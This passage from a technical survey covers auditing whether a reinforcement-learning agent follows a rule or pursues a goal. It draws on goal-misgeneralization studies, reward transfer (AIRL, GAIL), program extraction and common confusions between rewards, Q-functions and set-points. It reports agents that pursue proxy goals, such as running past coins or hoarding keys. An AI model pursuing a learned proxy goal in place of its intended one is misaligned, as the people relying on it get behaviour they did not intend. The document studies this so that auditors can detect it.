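The tests distinguish between three short programs, but other programs make the same predictions. For example, the rule "press the button that used to lead towards the coin" predicts LEFT in test A and RIGHT in test B, which is also what an agent would press if its goal were the coin and it didn't know about the swap.

Behavioural tests also cannot refute R_π, the reward for following the policy π, if π is the agent's complete policy. But nobody can write that reward down without already knowing the agent's actions in the test states, so the auditor cannot use it to predict them. If π is only the short rule "always RIGHT", R_π makes the same predictions as the rule, and a single LEFT action refutes both.

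### Test A in a video game

The best-known counterpart of test A is CoinRun with displaced coins, which the agents of Langosco and colleagues usually ran past. This behaviour is hard to measure because a CoinRun agent often hits a coin that happens to be in its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a standard trained agent collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins and a baseline agent collected 55.50%. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so an auditor who saw only the first figure could wrongly conclude that the agent was pursuing coins with moderate success. Putting the coin behind the agent, as in the corridor, avoids the problem of accidental collection.

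Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by calculating how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it. Their agents ran past the coin less often than such an agent would, so "move right" describes them well, but perhaps not completely.

Their test with a permeable end wall also showed that an auditor can infer two different goals from the same agent. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run through the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the agent went through and kept going. An auditor would therefore infer the goal "be at the wall" from the critic but "move right" from the agent's behavior.

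Even "move right" could be either a rule or a goal. Swapping the game's controls would not show which, because these agents were feedforward networks without memory, so the same image would lead to the same button press, as in the corridor.

Two other games in the same study used different kinds of change:

- **Colour against shape.** The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
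- **Keys and chests.** The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying.

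An auditor could not have predicted the first result from a general principle. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains how such goals can survive training. It calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still fall short on the true goal. Test A is distinguishing because an agent that goes to cell 10 and stays there misses the coin. Test B is not, because the coin is in cell 10. If returns range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average (0.01 if 1% of the levels are distinguishing). Training that stops within α of the best possible return may well produce such an agent.

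The theorem shows only that this can happen. In CoinRun, agents did much better when just 2% of their training levels were distinguishing ones, with the coin placed at random. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to go for coins wherever they were.

### Two questions that transfer studies merge

Researchers often say that a recovered reward "transfers" to a new environment, which can mean two things:

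- A new agent, trained on the recovered reward in the new environment, does the task well.
- The original agent, placed in the new environment without further training, acts as the reward predicts.

An engineer who needs a working robot cares how well a new agent trained on the recovered reward performs. That performance is not evidence about the original agent, which is the one an auditor needs to understand. Suppose an inference method was applied to the CoinRun agent's behavior in training and returned "reach the coin". A new agent trained on that reward, with coins in random places, would learn to collect them, so the reward would appear to transfer very well, even though the original agent would still run past the coins.

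Sapora and colleagues evaluate GRACE's reward code by training new agents on it, so the success rates they report are those of the new agents. In the classic experiments on changed dynamics, researchers also trained new agents on the recovered reward.

### Optimising a recovered reward again

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced AIRL, which trains a network to tell an expert's steps from a learner's and reads a reward from that network. To keep potential shaping out of the recovered reward, AIRL splits the network's output into two parts:

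f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms have the form of potential shaping and can absorb it, which leaves g as the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant when the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the connections between states meet a certain condition.

They tested this on a simulated four-legged "ant". They recovered a reward from the runs of an expert that moved forwards on all four legs, then disabled and shrank the two front legs and trained a new agent on that reward. For comparison, they used GAIL to train a policy to copy the expert on the healthy ant, then ran that policy unchanged on the disabled one.

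| What controlled the disabled ant | Average score |
|---|---|
| New agent trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New agent trained on GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAIL's copy of the expert, reused | −58.8 |

The agent trained on AIRL's reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. The policy GAIL copied did not move forwards at all, although it had been close to optimal on the healthy ant. On benchmarks where the environment did not change, AIRL and GAIL scored about the same, so having a reward helped only when the body changed.

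Restricting the reward to states also helped with transfer. In a maze where the team moved a wall, rewards that also depended on the action led new agents to retrace the old path, which was now blocked. On half-cheetah, a benchmark without transfer, the restriction lowered the score from 1,840 to 892.

This is good evidence that a reward can be more useful than a copied policy, but the copied policy is probably the better guide for an auditor who wants to know what the expert would do. AIRL's reward, which describes what the expert's designers wanted, predicts that the ant will find a new way to crawl forwards, while GAIL's copied policy predicts that the ant will fail. Fu and colleagues do not report running the expert itself on the disabled ant, but the expert would probably have failed too, because it was also a trained network and nothing in its training had prepared it for missing legs.

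### One environment or many

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the reward's advantage depends on where the demonstrations come from. The team generated random environments with 20 states and five actions, all with the same reward but different dynamics. They gave each method 100 demonstrations, from either one environment or a set of ten, and then tested it in 1,000 new environments. The figures give the worst loss of return, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In the "evenly different" sets, a reward learned in one environment transferred about equally badly to all the others. In the "mixed" sets, some pairs of environments were much more alike than others.

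| What the method learned | Evenly different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy, from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Single robust policy (RIME), from varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward, from all ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, from environments chosen by the method | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, the recovered reward performed worse than a copied policy. Such demonstrations leave parts of the reward undetermined, and a planner in a new environment may act on whatever values the method happened to give those parts. Demonstrations from varied environments helped greatly in the sets whose environments differed evenly, even for a method that learned only a policy. In the mixed sets, taking the ten environments in turn produced a reward that was barely better than a copied policy. The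 reward had a clear advantage only when the method chose the most informative environments.

When the team repeated the experiment with mazes, the method often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert then moved at random, which showed that it valued equally all the squares it could reach. An auditor could run a similar test in the corridor by removing the coin. An agent whose goal is the coin would have no reason to prefer either button, while "always RIGHT" and "reach cell 10" would both still predict RIGHT.

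However, Villin and colleagues assume that the expert knows each new environment's dynamics and acts optimally in it, apart from a known amount of randomness. Under that assumption, the original agent always does what its reward predicts, so the two meanings of transfer become the same. They extend their guarantee to imperfect experts by adding an error term proportional to how far the expert is from optimal. For a trained network that keeps its old behavior when the dynamics change, that error could be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

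### Race tracks that the car had never seen

Policy programs can also transfer well to new environments without matching the agent they came from. Verma and colleagues ran their TORCS programs and the neural oracles on four new tracks of similar difficulty to the training tracks. The programs finished all four, while the networks crashed on each one. Verma and colleagues saw this as a strength of programs, which it is if the program will drive the car. But an auditor who used the programs to predict whether the networks would finish would have been wrong on every track.

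NDPS selects programs partly for the reward they earn, so a program chosen only for fidelity to the network might have predicted the crashes better. The study did not measure how closely the programs' actions matched the networks' on the new tracks.

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly, not because they were programs. To test this, they trained new networks with a more cautious reward:

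β · (speed along the track) − (sideways speed) − (speed × distance from the centre line)

The original reward has β = 1. With β = 0.5, speed counts for half as much relative to the penalties. The last column gives the share of these cautious networks that finished each track, out of those that had learned to complete their training track:

| Unseen track | NDPS program, lap time | Original networks | Cautious networks that finished |
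|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-2 | 1:41 | crashed after 1,608 m | 76% |
| E-Road | 1:52 | crashed after 1,902 m | 69% |
| Alpine 2 | 3:17 | crashed after 1,688 m | 100% |
| Ruudskogen | 3:20 | crashed after 3,232 m | 100% |

The 100% figures come from only four networks, because the other 11 of the 15 trained on Aalborg never learned to complete a lap there. On the easier training track, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete a lap. Still, the results support the explanation that speed was the problem. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that faster NDPS programs, if the search found them, would also fail on new tracks.

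### Do programs generalise better than networks?

Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined two other benchmarks on which programs had appeared to generalise better. In Karel, a robot learns tasks on grids up to 12 cells wide and is then tested on a 100 by 100 grid. A network that received the whole grid as input scored zero or close to it on all five large tasks. A simpler network that received only the neighbouring cells and its own last action scored a perfect 1.00 on four of them, while programs found by the LEAPS method did so on two. The smaller input helped because it prevented the network from relying on details specific to small grids.

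Results were less clear in a parking task, where the car had to leave a tighter space than in training. The networks' success rate fell further, from 86% to 18%, but was still slightly higher than the programs', which fell from 26% to 16%. Two of the 30 programs and none of the networks solved all 100 test cases.

Programs had a clear advantage in a maze with few walls, where an agent must remember where it has been. A language model wrote a breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that keeps a queue of places to visit. The search solved both the 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 grids, while a network with memory scored about 0.1 on each. The comparison was somewhat uneven because breadth-first search assumes the agent can jump between distant cells.

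The inputs, the training reward and the need for structured memory explain these results better than a general advantage of programs over networks. The results also concern programs used in place of neural agents. The breadth-first search, for example, was not extracted from a neural agent, so its success on large mazes is not evidence of how one would behave there.

### Testing the original agent

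The most useful studies for an auditor put the original agent in a new situation without retraining it, as Brown and Young did with their maze agents. For each pair of objects, they ran an agent 100 times and counted how often it reached each object first. The pairs included a colour and two shapes that the agents had never seen in training. Object scores fitted to some of these pairs predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of the others, which is direct evidence that a simple reward can predict the original agent's behaviour.

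The result has two limits. First, the scores came from choices made outside training, and recordings of training could not have replaced them because the agents had trained with only one object in the maze at a time. Second, the dynamics never changed, so the experiment corresponds to test A, not test B. A rule such as "walk towards a cross if there is one" might have predicted many of the same choices. Brown and Young did not compare their scores with those of an extracted policy program, so their experiment does not show whether the goal description predicted more than such a rule would.

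Arghal and colleagues give an example where the obvious reward, for reaching the goal square, fails to predict what a language model does. The model solved every grid in which it needed a key to unlock a door. They then gave it grids with two paths, one of which contained a useless key. That reward gives no reason to pick up the key, but the model did so in 67.3% of runs. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions.

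An auditor can compare a rule and a goal by writing down what each predicts before running the agent. Only situations in which the predictions differ are informative. Suppose the auditor assumes that either program, if it is the right description, will still mispredict 5% of actions in a corridor with two buttons. When only one program predicts the agent's action, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19. Repeating nearly the same test adds little, because an agent that presses RIGHT in cell 7 with the coin in cell 4 will probably do so in cell 8 too, for the same reason.

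Finding informative situations by hand gets harder as environments grow. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies training methods that use an adversary to search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An auditor could adapt this search to find levels where the rule and the goal predict different actions, then run the unchanged agent in them.

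## Common ways the two are confused

Before comparing a policy with a reward, an auditor has to know which of the two a program represents and which agent it describes. Six mistakes are common, and the auditor can catch each one by asking a simple question.

### Names and diagrams that look alike

PIRL stands for programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, and its output is a policy. The name looks like a variety of inverse reinforcement learning because that is usually abbreviated IRL. Verma and colleagues say in a footnote that PIRL is pronounced "Pi-R-L", and π is the standard symbol for a policy.

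Automata cause a similar mix-up. A reward machine and a finite-state controller (a policy that uses a few internal nodes as memory) both look like circles joined by labelled arrows. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, define a reward machine by two functions:

next node = δ_u(current node, events)

reward = δ_r(current node, events)

A finite-state controller also moves between nodes, but it outputs an action instead of a reward.

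Even when a reward machine is correctly identified, a reader might mistake some of its nodes for subgoals when they only help the agent remember. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, pressing a button makes a cookie appear at random in one of two other rooms, and the agent can see only the room it is in. They draw three machines that all give a reward of 1 for eating a cookie and 0 otherwise. One has three nodes, and the best policy for it presses the button, checks the blue room and then checks the green room. Another has four nodes, which help the agent keep track of where the cookie is.

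Readers can distinguish a recovered reward from an extracted policy by checking whether the program outputs an action or a number and, if it outputs a number, what that number measures.

### Inverse methods that do not return a reward

Sapora and colleagues use GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) as a baseline for inverse reinforcement learning. But Ho and Ermon, who introduced GAIL in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), describe it as a way to bypass inverse reinforcement learning. They prove that inferring a reward and then training an agent on it amounts to finding a policy that visits states and takes actions about as often as the expert does. GAIL therefore looks for such a policy directly.

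GAIL trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, and rewards the learner for fooling it. This reward changes throughout training. Fu and colleagues point out that once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so the reward is the same for all of them. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) notes that the final discriminator cannot train a new policy from scratch. According to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), the expert's behaviour need not be optimal under the discriminator's reward.

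Other methods return a Q-function, which is easy to mistake for a reward because it also gives a number for each state and action. But a Q-value includes what happens after the action, so it depends on the dynamics. To get the reward back, one has to subtract that part, as *DO-IQS* (2025) does:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), summed over s′

In the three-cell corridor, with the coin in cell 3 and γ = 0.9, V is 0.90 in cell 1, 1.00 in cell 2 and 0 once the episode has ended. The same Q-values give different rewards depending on what the buttons do:

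| Move | Q-value | Reward with normal buttons | Reward with swapped buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT in cell 1 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.09 |
| RIGHT in cell 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 |
| LEFT in cell 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| RIGHT in cell 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.19 |

With normal buttons, the calculation recovers the coin reward. Using the Q-values themselves as rewards would produce the wrong behaviour even in the original corridor, because walking back and forth between cells 2 and 1 forever would return about 8.5, while taking the coin from cell 2 would return only 1.

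*IQ-Learn* (2021) fits a Q-function to demonstrations and then does this subtraction, using the state that followed each action. With ten demonstrations of Hopper, the total rewards it recovered for each episode correlated at 0.99 with the true totals. But *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that the method does not identify a unique reward. Adding any number c(s) to all the Q-values in state s leaves the policy unchanged but changes the reward by c(s) − γc(s′). This change is potential shaping, and much of it cancels over an episode, so a high correlation between episode totals does not rule it out.

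Mistaking the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), for the reward is harder to notice because the advantage does work as a reward in the original environment. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that an agent trained on the exact advantage has the same optimal policies as one trained on the true reward. But the advantage is close to R_π, the reward for following the policy. In the corridor it favours RIGHT in both cells whatever the buttons do, so it fails after a button swap, as the shaped reward for pressing RIGHT did.

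Fu and colleagues show that a method meant to recover a reward can return an advantage instead. In the simplest version of AIRL, the discriminator is D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), a form later used in GRACE's fitness function. When the learner matches the expert, D is ½, so exp(f) = π and f = log π. For the noisily optimal experts that the method assumes, log π is the advantage. They tested this in random environments with 16 states and four actions. When the learned reward could depend on the action, it was a shaped advantage, and a policy trained on it after the dynamics changed did only slightly better than random. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, it matched the true reward and led to optimal behaviour.

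Rewards learned from people's preferences may have the same problem. Suppose every step has a reward of −1, and a person compares two clips of two steps each, one heading toward the goal and the other heading away. Both clips total −2, but most people would prefer the first. Knox and colleagues argue that people often judge how good the decisions were, whereas the usual method fits a reward as if people were comparing totals. If so, what users of the method call a reward is an approximate advantage. Errors in the approximation can also give a loop a positive total, which would keep an agent from ever finishing.

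If the dynamics changed but the goal stayed the same, a Q-function or an advantage would generally change, while a reward that encodes only the goal would not. An auditor can use this difference to tell them apart.

### A set-point is not always a goal

The TORCS acceleration program is a rule for pressing the accelerator, and it contains the term `0.44 - RPM`. This term can be mistaken for part of the reward because it looks like an aim to run the engine at 0.44, and Verma and colleagues call the constant a "fixed target for the controller". But they computed the training reward for a lap from the car's speed, angle and position, not from engine speed.

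The rule does not even bring the engine to 0.44. When the engine speed is steady, the term for changes in speed is zero. If the speed is e below target, the other two terms add up to

3.97e + 0.01 × 5e = 4.02e

Suppose that holding a steady speed on a level road needs an acceleration setting of 0.2. Then e = 0.2/4.02 ≈ 0.05, and the engine settles at 0.39. If a climb needs a setting of 0.6, the engine settles at about 0.29. The program doesn't keep pressing the accelerator harder, as a driver who wanted 0.44 would, because its sum covers only the last five readings and so cannot build up over time.

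Treating 0.44 as a goal correctly predicts that the car will speed up when the engine is far below 0.44 and slow down when it is above. It also predicts roughly the right engine speed on roads that need little acceleration. It fails on the climb, and it would fail badly if the accelerator worked in reverse, because the program would then push the engine further from 0.44.

The auditor can expose this mistake by checking what the agent does when its usual correction is not enough. The goal description is useful if the agent tries something else to reach the value, but if it only repeats the formula, the auditor should predict its behaviour from the formula.

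### A recogniser is not always a goal

A reward fitted to tell an agent's states from other states may describe only where the agent tends to be. If a classifier sees equal numbers of both, the score that separates them best is

score(s) = ln( share of the agent's time in s / share of the comparison runs' time in s )

Suppose the audited agent walks straight down the ten-cell corridor, spending 10% of its time in cell 9. If the comparison runs come from a random agent that spends 1% of its time there, cell 9 scores ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ 2.3. If they come from an agent that often stalls next to the coin and spends 40% of its time in cell 9, the score is ln(0.10/0.40) ≈ −1.4. The choice of comparison agent therefore changes whether cell 9 looks desirable or undesirable, even though the audited agent is the same in both cases.

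GRACE's fitness measures this kind of separation, and its reward for the Hopper robot shows the result. Sapora and colleagues gave the language model statistics, such as means and percentiles, on how each feature differed between expert and other runs. According to comments in the finished program, "expert states are typically positive" in one feature, and large values of others are a "learner indicator". These are differences between two sets of recordings, and some may be side effects of hopping, such as the usual angle of a joint. The program can still train a good hopper, because a robot that reproduces the expert's typical readings will probably hop. Success in training is therefore weak evidence that the expert's behaviour was directed at those readings.

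The auditor should check whether the program depends on the choice of comparison runs, for example by refitting it with comparison runs from a different agent while keeping the original agent's runs the same. Terms that disappear or change sign are poor candidates for a goal.

### The designers' task can replace the agent's goal

As with the coin in the corridor, a language model shown recordings of a familiar game may write down the game's usual objective, regardless of what the recorded agent is doing.

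*Residual Reward Models* (2025) shows that a model can identify the quantities in a task's reward from a few hints, without seeing an agent act. The model wrote a reward for a simulated walking robot without seeing the benchmark's own reward. Its only hints were two constants, `_STAND_HEIGHT` and `_WALK_SPEED`, and four functions for reading the physics. It chose the same three quantities as the official reward (forward speed, uprightness and torso height), but combined them badly, so its reward favoured standing still.

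Familiar names can also override the evidence. *When Names Disappear* (2025) changed the inputs to known pieces of code and asked models to predict the new outputs. Models occasionally gave the old outputs instead. Disguising the names in the code as well made this much rarer, and often eliminated it.

Renaming things does not fully solve the problem, however. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe under new rules that kept the same structure, and models often recognised the game anyway. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write programs for an environment's dynamics and reward. Generic class names in the code interface had no detectable effect on the programs, but performance fell as the researchers withheld more information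 about what things meant.

Badly chosen names also cause errors. *Lomekwi* (2026) used invented words such as "varmkey", and a model made up a fantasy game around them, including hints and objects that did not exist. The model solved none of 40 episodes with another set of labels, which were hard to remember and copy.

None of these experiments asked a model to infer the goal of an agent that had the wrong one. A direct test would use an agent trained on an unusual reward. In a game like CoinRun, an experimenter could train one agent to reach the coin and another to touch crates and avoid the coin. The experimenter would first move the crates and coins around to check that the second agent really does go for crates, since it might have acquired some other goal. A language model would then write reward programs under four conditions:

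| Recordings | Names | What the answer "reach the coin" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | Familiar | The model can guess the usual task from the names |
| Coin agent | Familiar | Little, because a guess would give the same answer |
| Crate agent | Familiar | The usual task has outweighed the behaviour |
| Crate agent | Neutral, with no instruction | The model recognised the game anyway, or could not interpret the behaviour |

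The experimenter should also change the layout of the levels in the last condition. *WATERFALL* (2026), a system for writing rewards, randomises layouts and leaves out the mission text to reduce reliance on remembered tasks. Each condition also needs many repetitions. When Six and colleagues sent the same request 50 times, the model returned an exactly correct program only 36% of the time.

An auditor who has no time for the full experiment can still run the model without the recordings and see what it writes.

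### Rewards written for a new agent

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, use a language model and an evolutionary search to produce rewards in Python. GRACE does the same, so it is easy to cite the two together as methods that recover rewards. But Eureka does not take any agent's behaviour as a starting point. Its inputs are a description of the task, the environment's source code and a fitness function F that scores how well a trained policy does the task. In each round:

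1. The language model (GPT-4 in the experiments) writes 16 reward programs.
2. Eureka trains a new policy on each program and scores it with F.
3. The language model receives the best program, along with a record of how each part of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The two problems are different:

| | What the search looks for |
|---|---|
| Eureka | a reward R that maximises F(policy trained on R) |
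| Inverse reinforcement learning | a reward R for which planner(R) acts like the observed agent |

The rewards Eureka wrote trained better policies than rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Its rewards were often only weakly correlated with the human ones, so very different rewards can train an agent to do the same task.

A reward program written by Eureka is the training reward of any robot trained on it. But it doesn't establish what goal the robot acquired, because a robot can learn a different goal from the one it was trained on, which is called goal misgeneralization.

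The phrase "learning reward machines" can lead to the same mistake. Toro Icarte and colleagues learn reward machines from recordings of an exploring agent, but they choose the machine that best predicts what the agent will observe next. This machine serves as a memory for a new learner and does not explain why the exploring agent acted as it did.

An auditor can ask which existing agent's actions the method used as evidence. If there was none, the program cannot be an inferred goal.

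### What an audit report should state

An audit report can prevent these mistakes by including six pieces of information. The example entries are invented:

| Possible confusion | What to state | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Similar names | What the program takes in and returns | "Takes a game state and returns a number" |
| Q-function or advantage read as a reward | What the method fitted, and the dynamics used to convert it | "Fitted a Q-function; computed rewards from the simulator's transitions" |
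| Set-point read as a goal | What happened when the usual correction fell short | "On a steep climb, engine speed settled at 0.29, not 0.44" |
| Recogniser read as a goal | The source of the comparison runs, and the result with a different source | "Random agent; the bonus for cell 9 changed sign with runs from a half-trained agent" |
| Designers' task read as the agent's goal | Everything the language model saw, and its answers without recordings and for a control agent | "Saw object names but no instruction; wrote 'coin' in 18 of 20 attempts without recordings" |
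| Reward written for training | The agent whose actions the method used, and the number of runs | "Final version of the audited agent, 500 runs" |
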